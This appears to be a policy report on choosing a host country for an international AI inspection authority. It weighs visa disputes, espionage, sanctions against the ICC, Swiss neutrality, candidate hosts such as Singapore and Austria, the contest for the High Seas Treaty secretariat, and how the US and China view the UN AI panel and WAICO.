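A host country controls the border an international body's delegates must cross, the electricity its computers use and the police outside its door. It is also well placed to spy on the body. A headquarters agreement limits what the host may do openly, but it does little to stop spying. The agreement also doesn't bind other countries, which can act against the body through its banks and software suppliers.

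### Entry

In its headquarters agreement with the United Nations (1947), the United States promised not to impede travel to the UN's district in New York by member states' representatives, UN officials, experts on UN missions, accredited journalists or anyone else the UN invites on official business. The promise applies whatever the relations between the United States and the visitor's government. The United States must also issue any visas these visitors need promptly and free of charge.

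When Congress approved the agreement, it added that nothing in it should weaken the United States' right to safeguard its security. The United States reads this as permission to turn away people it considers dangerous, but the UN has never accepted that reading. In 1953 Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, conceded that the Americans could exclude someone if there was clear and convincing evidence that the trip was a cover for acting against their security. In return, they assured him they would consult him about serious cases. Both sides preferred this to settling the legal question. In a *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State for Administration* (Lourie, 1953), the State Department advised its UN representative to seek a practical solution rather than a dispute.

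The compromise failed in November 1988, when Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), asked for a visa to address the General Assembly. Secretary of State George Shultz refused it on national security grounds. The UN's legal counsel replied that the United States had not even alleged that Arafat would do anything in New York to threaten American security, and had not consulted the Secretary-General, according to the UN's *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). The Assembly asked the United States to reconsider, but the US government saw "no basis for changing our decision", according to the Assembly's resolution on the dispute.

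The Assembly then voted by 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the American delegate, Herbert Okun, disliked the idea but said the United States would not oppose the move and would attend. Arafat spoke in Geneva on 13 December, eleven days after the vote. The UN could move quickly because it already had a large conference building there and an arrangement with the Swiss government. An inspectorate with laboratories and secret archives would take much longer to move.

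In August 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and 80 other officials (Lee, *U.S. revokes visas of Palestinian president, other officials*, 2025). This time the Assembly stayed in New York. It voted 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let Abbas speak by video, and China's delegate called the American refusal "a blatant violation of its international obligations" (United Nations, 2025). The United States denied the Palestinian delegation visas again in September 2026, although diplomats already accredited to the UN could still attend (Newsday, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*, 2026).

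Other countries had trouble that month too. Sudan complained that its leader had missed the Assembly for lack of a visa. Uganda brought five officials instead of its usual 30 to 50, according to *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (Bociurkiw, 2026). At a UN committee in November, the American delegate said that her government took its obligations seriously but kept its authority over matters outside them (*UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions*, News Made Clear, 2026).

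The United States has also admitted people it had much stronger reasons to keep out. The State Department's 1950 *Memorandum by the Legal Adviser* (Fisher) considered whether American law allowed visas for representatives of China's new communist government, which Washington did not recognise. That November a Chinese delegation came to New York and addressed the Security Council while Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea. The agreement's text has not changed since, so the difference lies in how willing the host is to honour it.

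Visa disputes would be more technical for an AI authority. A delegate can give a speech by video, but an analyst who has to examine secret records in a guarded room must be there in person. Some of the best-qualified Chinese analysts would come from universities that also do military research, and an American host might sincerely suspect them of spying. A Chinese host could have the same suspicion of Americans who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA).

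### Who restricts Chinese AI scientists?

According to an argument from June 2026, travel restrictions on Chinese scientists would empty an international AI body. Two governments impose these restrictions, and a host could do something about only one government's.

China's own government discourages its leading AI researchers from going abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had advised AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was urgent, though they had not formally banned such trips. Officials feared that travellers might give away secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Since 2020, the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it says support China's military.

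A visa does not help a scientist whose own government will not let them leave. Beijing could exempt the people it wanted to send from its travel restrictions, and if it had joined the authority it would want Chinese experts inside. The more likely problem is that Beijing would choose who went, perhaps sending only people it trusted to report back. It might be more relaxed about travel if the authority were based outside the American alliance system. But every member would have to promise to let its people leave, so that promise belongs in the authority's founding treaty, not in an agreement with the host.

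### Premises and power

American police and officials may not enter the UN's district on official business without the Secretary-General's consent, and nobody may seize property there without it. The United States also promised to use its powers to keep the district supplied with electricity, water and telephone lines. If a supply fails, the government must give the UN's needs the same importance as those of its own essential agencies.

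Congress tested this protection in 1987, when it passed a law to close the PLO's observer mission in New York. Under the headquarters agreement, a panel of three arbitrators decides disputes that negotiation cannot settle. The United States refused to go to arbitration, and in April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised that it was obliged to. Two months later, before any arbitrator had heard the case, an American judge kept the mission open by ruling that the law did not apply to it.

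An AI authority that ran its own tests would depend on electricity far more than a diplomatic conference does. If it used 10,000 advanced chips, and each drew about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, it would need 15 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. Generators could keep the lights on and protect the records, but running the chips on diesel for months would be hard. The host could cut the supply without openly breaking its word, by blaming a shortage on the grid. An authority that only kept records and analysed inspectors' reports would need only an ordinary office supply, so its host would have much less power over it.

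### Spying

Under a 1946 convention, the UN's archives and documents are inviolable wherever they are. Other international bodies have similar protection under their own agreements. But a host that breaks this rule does so in secret, so the body rarely has evidence to take to an arbitrator.

In 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor. According to the documents, the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in 2012 and had also caught Chinese intelligence trying to spy on the UN. The United States and China, the two governments an AI authority most needs, have therefore probably both spied on an organisation they belong to.

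A host can also protect a body from spies. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague. Their hired car was parked beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, with equipment in the boot for hacking its Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was then working on the Salisbury poisoning and the attack on Douma. The Dutch expelled the four and, in October, published the evidence, including train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory had analysed the Salisbury samples. Russia said the visit had been routine.

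British intelligence helped the Dutch with the case. Moscow distrusts the Netherlands as a host because it belongs to NATO, but that membership also helped the Dutch defend the OPCW against Russia. A neutral country with a small intelligence service might be less partial but less able to protect the body from spies. It would be worth asking any candidate host how well it could detect an American or Chinese operation, and whether it would dare to publish what it found.

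Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, shows how a foreign government can use a neutral country's reputation. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 2020 the Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept control until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company and failed to keep the cabinet properly informed.

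The machines also compromised Algeria, the go-between in the Tehran hostage crisis. Both Algeria and Iran used Crypto equipment, so the United States could learn what Iran was thinking without Algeria betraying anyone. The head of the NSA at the time later said the agency could answer about 85% of President Jimmy Carter's questions about Iran's reactions.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they correctly suspected its ties to the West. China would have the same reason to distrust Swiss or Singaporean monitoring equipment that it could not take apart.

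### Sanctions and suppliers

A country can put pressure on a body without hosting it or belonging to it. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not a member, but President Trump authorised sanctions on ICC staff in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. They freeze any assets the staff have in the United States and largely cut them off from the American financial system, to which nearly all international banks have close ties (The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer*).

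The first official on the list was the prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft answered that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". Khan lost access in both accounts, but it remains disputed whether Microsoft or the court cut him off. If the court did it to avoid losing Microsoft's services altogether, the sanctions had their effect without the company having to act.

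By September 2026 the United States had sanctioned 13 of the International Criminal Court's officials and staff, including several judges. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German product, paid salaries months in advance, and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. The court had also decided to drop every information system from companies under American jurisdiction, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026).

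But American sanctions could deter European suppliers too. CNews reported later that month that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, had turned down contracts with the court because it feared being sanctioned itself. The Netherlands, as host country, could not guarantee the court the services of a local company.

On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution (The Straits Times' *US imposes sanctions on International Criminal Court*, 2026). According to Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), the US gave the court and its supporters six months to respond. Rubio said that "either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC". Three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the earlier sanctions on them (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

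The quarrel is partly about consent, which makes it an imperfect guide to AI. *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in its members' territory even when the accused comes from a country that never joined. Washington replies that no international body may judge Americans without American consent. The United States would give that consent by joining an AI authority, but if it later withdrew and the authority then published findings about American companies, the authority would be in much the same position as the court. In an interview with Anderson (*US sanctions*, 2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne says he thinks Washington may be treating the court as an "institutional pilot". If so, other international bodies could expect the same methods.

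An AI authority would have more suppliers to lose than the court did. American companies design most of the advanced chips outside China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, including many made abroad with American technology, and it could extend such restrictions to the authority's host. The authority could buy Chinese chips as a second source, but then China could cut off spare parts, and each rival would worry about what the other had built into the hardware.

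Renting computing power from a cloud company would avoid the wait for chips but could expose the authority's data to the company's home government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. An agreement with Switzerland, say, would not protect records the authority kept with Amazon or Alibaba from these laws. The authority would need its own machines, or encryption whose keys the cloud company never held.

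### What should a headquarters agreement contain?

A good agreement could remove many of the host's legal excuses and give the authority time to react if the host broke its word, but the protections are uneven.

| Danger | What the agreement could provide | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The host delays a visa | Long-term visas for a list of staff | The host ignores the clause while arbitrators deliberate |
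| A local court demands data | Immunity for data and equipment, even in a contractor's hands | A foreign court gives orders to the contractor |
| The power fails | Priority supply and the right to run generators | A long shortage stops work that needs many chips |
| The host becomes hostile | A reserve seat in another country | The move takes months, or thieves attack the reserve |
| Foreign spies attack | A duty to protect the authority and warn it | The host spies too, or keeps quiet about an ally |
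| Another country imposes sanctions | A promise by the host to keep local banking and services open | Companies refuse to take the risk |

The chemical weapons treaty that the OPCW enforces gives each member 30 days to issue visas to the inspectors on an agreed list. The visas must allow multiple entries and be valid for at least two years. This rule covers travel to inspected countries, but an AI authority could demand the same from its host. Governments would then argue about individuals when the list was drawn up, rather than during a crisis when one rival urgently wanted its expert admitted. If the host had new evidence against someone, it could show it to the director or a small panel, along the lines of Hammarskjöld's compromise.

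Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the centre without permission. An AI authority could ask for the same immunity for its servers. But if a host decided to break the agreement, its police could reach the servers in an hour, while arbitration takes months. No later ruling can undo the copying of an advanced model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), though the delay does limited harm if the police seize only inspection schedules, which soon go out of date.

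The authority should therefore hold as little as it can. It could test models on the companies' own computers and take away only the results, or encrypt the weights it stores and keep part of the key in another country. Testing on the companies' computers would make the authority more dependent on the companies' honesty, but would leave the host much less to steal.

A reserve seat involves a similar choice. To move as quickly as in 1988, the authority would need a second building, a signed agreement with a second host and up-to-date copies of its records, but each extra copy could also be stolen. If each site had a 2% chance of a serious theft each year, independently of the other, the chance of a theft at one or both would be almost 4%. It would make sense for the authority to copy staff files, inspection reports and software to the reserve, but not any model weights it holds.

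A reserve seat in another country would also improve the host's behaviour, because the host would know that the authority could leave. This works only if the reserve host relies on different countries from the first. If both hosts depended on the United States for chips, banking and defence, the second seat would do little to reassure China, and the same American sanctions could reach both.

An agreement with a host cannot bind the United States or China, but the members could promise one another in the founding treaty not to sanction the authority's staff or suppliers, and to let chips and payments through. They could also pay a year's budget in advance and keep spare hardware at the seat, so that the work would not stop at once if a country broke its promise. The ICC used last year's warning to prepare, and an AI authority could prepare from its first day.

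## Which countries can the United States and China still accept as neutral ground?

No country is neutral ground for every pair of rivals. A country gains that status by staying out of the rivals' quarrel or by getting on with both sides, and a single decision can end it. Finland stayed out of the Cold War alliances and hosted the opening of the SALT arms talks in 1969. It joined NATO in April 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia no longer has any reason to treat it as neutral.

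The United States and China have sometimes relied on countries that were not neutral to host or arrange their talks. Their ambassadors began meeting in Geneva in 1955 and moved in 1958 to Warsaw, the capital of a Soviet ally. In 1971 Pakistan, which had a defence pact with Washington and close ties to Beijing, arranged Henry Kissinger's secret flight to China. In that case, a country friendly with both governments served as well as a neutral one. But the host of an AI authority would have to protect far more than one secret trip, and would have to do so for years.

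### What Swiss neutrality covers

Switzerland has the longest record of neutrality of any candidate. The law of neutrality dates from the Hague Conventions of 1907 and mainly concerns war. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's (FDFA) *Neutrality* (2026), a neutral state must stay out of wars between other states, give the parties no military support and keep them off its territory. If it restricts private exports of military equipment, it must treat both sides alike. In return, its territory is inviolable.

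The policy of neutrality is everything else a neutral state does to make its neutrality believable, and the government can adjust it as circumstances change. This includes economic sanctions. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland announced that it would adopt the European Union's sanctions. It has since adopted most of them, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* acknowledges. But it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine, because it would not have supplied Russia either. In the government's view, Switzerland had changed its policy but still followed the law of neutrality.

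Moscow rejected this distinction. It put Switzerland on its list of "unfriendly" countries, and in August 2022 it refused to let the Swiss represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. When Russian and American officials met in February 2025, they chose Riyadh, and that May Russia and Ukraine held talks in Istanbul. Turkey belongs to NATO but has not joined the sanctions, so Moscow seems to have cared more about sanctions than about alliances.

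Russia's opinion of Switzerland is only indirect evidence of China's. Switzerland has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014, and it did not join the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China therefore has less to complain about than Russia, but it has seen how quickly Swiss policy can change in a war.

### The vote of 27 September 2026

A popular initiative was meant to take this choice away from the Swiss government. It would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution and barred Switzerland from cooperating with any military alliance unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have banned sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions through Switzerland.

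The right-wing Swiss People's Party led the campaign for the initiative. Supporters argued that Switzerland had moved too close to the EU and NATO, especially since the invasion of Ukraine, according to Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026). They thought a fixed rule would make the country a more useful mediator, because both sides in a war would know in advance how Switzerland would act.

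The Swiss government wanted to keep deciding on sanctions case by case and working with other countries where that made Switzerland safer. It argued that neutrality is a means of protecting the country, not an end in itself, and that sanctions on a state that breaks international law support the international order.

Voters rejected the initiative by 70.15% to 29.85%, and every canton voted against it. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis called the result "not a vote against neutrality". That is fair, since both camps claimed to be defending neutrality. But the vote does show what kind of neutrality the Swiss want, and Burkhalter (2026) had pointed out in *Is International Geneva still neutral ground?* that this referendum, unlike many others, mattered to Geneva's international organisations.

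The difference would matter to an AI authority if China attacked Taiwan. The EU might impose sanctions on China, but the UN could not, because China has a veto. If the initiative had passed, Switzerland probably could not have joined the EU's sanctions once other states were fighting China, but because it failed, Switzerland can. The law of neutrality might not apply at first, because it covers only wars between states and Switzerland does not recognise Taiwan as one.

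A yes vote might have reassured Beijing, but Washington could have worried about a host that couldn't join sanctions and had to limit its security cooperation with the West, perhaps including cooperation against spies. A narrower promise would be more useful to both governments. Switzerland could agree in the headquarters agreement that no sanctions it adopts will ever apply to the authority's staff, payments or equipment.

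### Geneva is still busy, and other cities want its business

Rival states have continued to meet in Geneva. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI there on 14 May 2024, and the two countries negotiated over tariffs there a year later. Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and Switzerland will host the next world AI summit there on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

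These meetings show that Geneva is convenient and that neither rival objects to it. They are weaker evidence that either would trust it with inspection records. After Geneva, the tariff talks moved to London, Stockholm and Madrid, all in NATO countries, and then to Kuala Lumpur. China was evidently willing to meet on the territory of America's allies for a few days of talks.

Geneva is also losing staff. American cuts to UN funding have led organisations to cut jobs or move them to cheaper cities. Swissinfo's *More than 2,800 jobs lost in International Geneva since Trump took office* (2026) gave that total in mid-September. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, put the number of posts cut or moved at more than 3,000, about a fifth of the city's UN jobs. The International Organization for Migration's Geneva staff has fallen from about 1,000 to 600.

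*Rival cities vie to 'poach' international organisations from Geneva* (Ruehl, 2026) describes EU capitals and Gulf states competing for these organisations and their staff. Guancha lists Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as competitors. Switzerland has responded with 269 million francs until 2029 for conference buildings, data storage and better working conditions.

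Competition of this kind would give an AI authority more leverage in negotiating a headquarters agreement. But the government that makes the best offer may be the one that most wants the prestige of hosting, which would give it a motive to overlook violations.

Guancha expects Geneva to keep the diplomats and decision-makers while personnel, computing and research move to cheaper places. An AI authority should be careful about saving money this way, because its personnel files would show who the inspectors are and where they travel. The city where those files were kept would need as much protection as the headquarters.

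### What does Switzerland want from AI governance?

Swiss environment minister Albert Rösti said in July 2026 that international governance of AI is a good thing if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). That position suits a forum and might also reassure Washington. A strict inspectorate, however, would have to seek privileges and protection from a government that doubted it was needed.

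In *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral*, Ibrahim (2026) asks whether a country can still be neutral when it depends on both powers for its digital technology. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, an open language model they had trained on a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Sunrise, one of the country's main mobile operators, built its 5G network with equipment from China's Huawei.

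Switzerland depends more on the United States, and that dependence is easier to exploit. In August 2025 President Trump imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, more than twice the rate for the EU, and lowered it to 15% only after Switzerland made concessions. After that experience, the Swiss government could hesitate to defend an inspector whose report angered Washington.

### How do the other candidates compare?

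Neither the United States nor China has had to say which third country it would accept, because China has put its own AI organisation in Shanghai and the United States does not want a global authority. The candidates' alliances, investments and records as hosts give some idea of how each might judge them.

| Candidate | Alliances and sanctions | Stake in the AI race | Record as host |
|---|---|---|---|
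| Austria | Outside NATO, but bound by EU sanctions | Small AI industry that relies on American chips | The IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organisation |
| Singapore | No formal alliance, but American forces use its bases | State fund GIC has invested in Anthropic | The APEC secretariat and the 2018 Trump–Kim summit |
| Qatar | Home to a large American air base | State fund QIA has invested in Anthropic | Talks between the United States and the Taliban |
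| UAE | Close military partner of the United States | Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI | The International Renewable Energy Agency |
| Kenya | American "major non-NATO ally" since 2024, with large debts to China | Very small AI industry | The UN's environment and housing agencies |

Discussions of neutrality tend to overlook the conflicts of interest that a host's investments create. If inspectors found that Anthropic had broken a limit on training, Singapore and Qatar could lose money on their investments. Switzerland has a similar conflict because its central bank holds billions of dollars in shares of American technology companies, including Nvidia. A host could reduce the problem by selling its direct stakes in the companies under inspection.

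All these countries would also need American permission for the most advanced American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that exempted 18 close partners from new limits on the number of AI chips a country could buy. Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, Qatar, the UAE and Kenya were not among them. The Trump administration dropped the rule before the limits took effect, but the list shows that Washington did not count any of the six among its most trusted partners in this technology, which Beijing might find mildly encouraging.

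Singapore has had the most practice at dealing with both powers at once. It hosts the secretariat of APEC, an economic forum that includes the United States, China and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"). In April 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and other countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. But Singapore is not legally neutral, and in 2022 it imposed sanctions on Russia without waiting for the UN.

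Singapore's handling of a suspected agent in 2017 suggests how it might treat spying on an AI authority. It expelled Huang Jing, a prominent professor, for working with a foreign country's intelligence service to influence Singapore's policy, but it never named the country. Singapore may well be able to catch a Chinese or American spy, but the other rival would also want to know whose spy it was.

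Austria's advantage is that it already hosts the IAEA's inspectors. An AI authority could use the agency's experience with secure laboratories and confidential reports, and the United States and China both keep diplomats in Vienna who understand inspections. Beijing sees Austria's EU membership as a weakness, because EU sanctions on China would bind Austria, whereas Switzerland could decline to adopt them. EU governments must agree on sanctions unanimously, so Austria could in theory block them, but it would come under heavy pressure not to.

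Spying is another problem with Austria as a host. For decades the law made espionage a crime only if it harmed Austria, which helped make Vienna popular with foreign agents. In 2024, after police arrested a former Austrian intelligence officer on suspicion of spying for Russia, the justice minister proposed extending the law to protect international organisations based in the country. An AI authority should insist on that protection before moving to Austria.

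The Gulf states have money, electricity and good relations with many governments, but they depend heavily on the United States for defence and AI. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Gulf hosts are also in physical danger. In 2025 Iran fired missiles at the American base in Qatar, and Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha. In June 2026 Dubai pledged 2.5 billion dirhams to support businesses as it tried to protect its standing as a hub (The Business Times, *Dubai enlists businesses to help secure hub status after Iran war shock*, 2026).

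Kenya has ties to both powers, and the UN is already moving jobs to Nairobi. Kenya would be a good place to host a forum or train officials from countries without frontier AI. It would have more trouble protecting an inspectorate's secrets from two of the world's most capable intelligence services.

A host has to satisfy whichever rival trusts it less. In the earlier worked example, if each state gives the other a 60% chance of restraint, restraint pays only when both put the chance that the other has captured the inspector at about 17% or less. A host that both rivals put at 15% would pass, while one that Washington put at 0% and Beijing at 20% would fail despite its lower average. Switzerland and Singapore seem most likely to pass because neither rival has an overwhelming reason to reject them. Austria comes close behind, and would move ahead if sharing the IAEA's expertise mattered more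 than staying outside the EU. Beijing probably wouldn't trust the Gulf states enough for them to pass.

### The contest for the High Seas Treaty's seat

A dispute over a much less sensitive body shows how hard it has become to agree on a seat. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in the parts of the ocean that belong to no country, took effect on 17 January 2026. Its members need a home for the secretariat, the office that prepares meetings and circulates information. Belgium had offered Brussels and Chile had offered Valparaíso. The day before the treaty took effect, China made a surprise bid to host it in the port city of Xiamen, according to AFP's *China bids to host secretariat of new high seas treaty* (2026).

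China made by far the biggest offer. Dialogue Earth's *Behind the race to host the high seas treaty* reports that China promised free offices and accommodation and five years of free utilities, which it said would save the secretariat at least $70 million. It also pledged $3 million to help delegates from developing countries attend meetings, while Belgium pledged $70,000. China reasonably complained that Asia has no comparable ocean institution, whereas Hamburg and Kingston, Jamaica, each have one.

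Critics doubted whether China would be an impartial host. It owns the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet and has resisted new marine reserves in the Antarctic, so it would host a body whose decisions might restrict its own ships. When a German delegate asked how China would ensure that campaigners and experts could attend, the deputy foreign minister, Hua Chunying, answered that everyone would be welcome. Pallavi Kishore, a law professor who has studied treaty secretariats, told Dialogue Earth that a host could in theory pressure staff of its own nationality, but that powerful states exert influence wherever a secretariat is based. UBC News' *What does China’s host bid mean for the High Seas Treaty?* (2026) says much depends on whether the members adopt transparent and enforceable rules that let the secretariat resist its host.

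On 6 November Belgium and Chile merged their bids. Valparaíso would host the secretariat, and Brussels would host committee meetings and the computers for the treaty's information-sharing system. The two governments called this "a contribution to facilitate an effective decision", as quoted in China Economic Net's *Splitting the BBNJ Secretariat falls short of the treaty’s own tests* (2026). China called it a backroom deal. Its foreign ministry said that only the members together could settle these matters, and that separating the secretariat from its information system would raise costs, according to Xinhua's *China points to problems with Belgium-Chile joint candidature* (2026). A researcher at a Chinese state institute compared the merger to two bidders rigging a three-way contest, in Fan and Zhang's *Belgium-Chile alliance in race against China on BBNJ Agreement seen as ‘betrayal’* (2026).

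The US State Department then applauded the joint bid, although the United States has not joined the treaty. China's envoy for the bid, Yi Xianliang, replied that the choice was a matter for the members, according to the Chinese state site's *Enviado chino aboga por Xiamen como sede de la Secretaría del Acuerdo* (2026). If Washington cares who hosts the office of a marine conservation treaty it has not joined, it will care far more about who hosts an AI authority.

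The contest had no winner by early December 2026, and Chinese state media were still arguing against the joint bid on 2 December, in People's Daily Online's *BBNJ secretariat site selection* (2026). The members are due to decide at their first conference, planned for 11 to 22 January 2027 in New York. They would first seek consensus and then hold a secret ballot in which a bid needs two-thirds of the votes to win, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). China says that most members support Xiamen, but a simple majority would not be enough. If all 88 parties the treaty had in the spring voted, the winner would need 59 votes, and 30 could block it. The merger makes it easier to keep a blocking third together, because if Brussels and Valparaíso had competed separately, some supporters of the losing bid might have switched to Xiamen.

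Before the merger, Li Shuo, a climate policy expert at the Asia Society, had suggested a compromise in which China would provide the buildings and experienced people from Chile and the EU would run the secretariat. For an AI authority, this would help little if the buildings were in China or the United States, because whoever controls a building can bug it. The High Seas Treaty can work with a seat that a third of its members opposed, but an AI authority could not work if the other members outvoted the United States or China on its location. Those two governments would have to agree on a short list of acceptable hosts before the other members chose among them.

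## How do the United States and China regard the AI bodies that already exist?

No existing AI body can inspect a data centre as of December 2026. The only one that both the United States and China actively support is the direct dialogue between their two governments. China also backs the UN's work on AI and has founded an organisation in Shanghai, while the United States opposes the UN's role and has gathered partners around its own technology. An AI authority that joined one of these bodies would start with that body's staff and members, but also with the suspicion it already faces in Washington or Beijing.

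### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members review existing research and publish a report every year. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says they come from universities, companies, governments, civil society and international organisations. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. Martha Palmer of the United States and Jian Wang of China are both members, but members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

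When Secretary-General António Guterres sent the Assembly his list of names for the panel in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the panel by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia joined Russia and China in voting for the panel, according to Newsday.

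The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so the United States seems to object to any UN role in AI. Ukraine objected to one expert, nominated by Russia, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. An AI authority would face both kinds of objection, but Ukraine's kind would be easier to answer because the authority could replace the person.

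China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI of their own, as a "core issue". Beijing gives up very little by supporting the panel, because the panel does not enter laboratories or ask governments for secrets.

During the negotiations over the panel, the bloc of developing countries, which works with China, wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel and a bigger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any way for governments to guide it, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The United States therefore voted against a panel whose independence from governments was largely a demand of its own allies. A more independent design would probably not have changed its vote.

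The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's figures, which show that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel also warned that governments may have to act before the evidence of a danger is clear. But its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

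A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel had shown that it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). They point out that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry) but gave no amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests, and its secretariat belongs to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims.

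They also criticise the report's methods. The panel warned against relying on companies' tests of their own models, yet took much of its evidence on AI capabilities from those companies. Its task includes recording disagreement among scientists, but it presented a broad consensus and added only that "no member endorses every point". The report heavily emphasises catastrophic risk, which is close to the research interests of some prominent members, and the panel did not explain how it chose its priorities.

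Tucker and his colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from people who wanted it to fail. A rival could most easily exploit the panel's funding. Germany, Japan and Spain are all American allies, so if a future report embarrassed Chinese companies, Beijing could point to who had paid for it.

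### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN member states had a place there, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China's emphasis on capacity-building is therefore popular with other governments, whatever China's motives.

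The United States had also called the Dialogue overreach, but it still sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the meeting, where she spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. Washington evidently accepts a forum where it can state its position without promising anything.

The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's members serve until February 2029. Delegates to that session will need American visas, so the United States, which never wanted the meeting, could hamper it.

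The UN has the best membership of any candidate to host an AI authority. A majority in the General Assembly could create the authority over American objections, as it did with the panel. But while the panel can work from published research without American help, an inspectorate would need American permission to visit most of the world's largest AI data centres.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

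Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it is based. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO is open to any state, but Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system.

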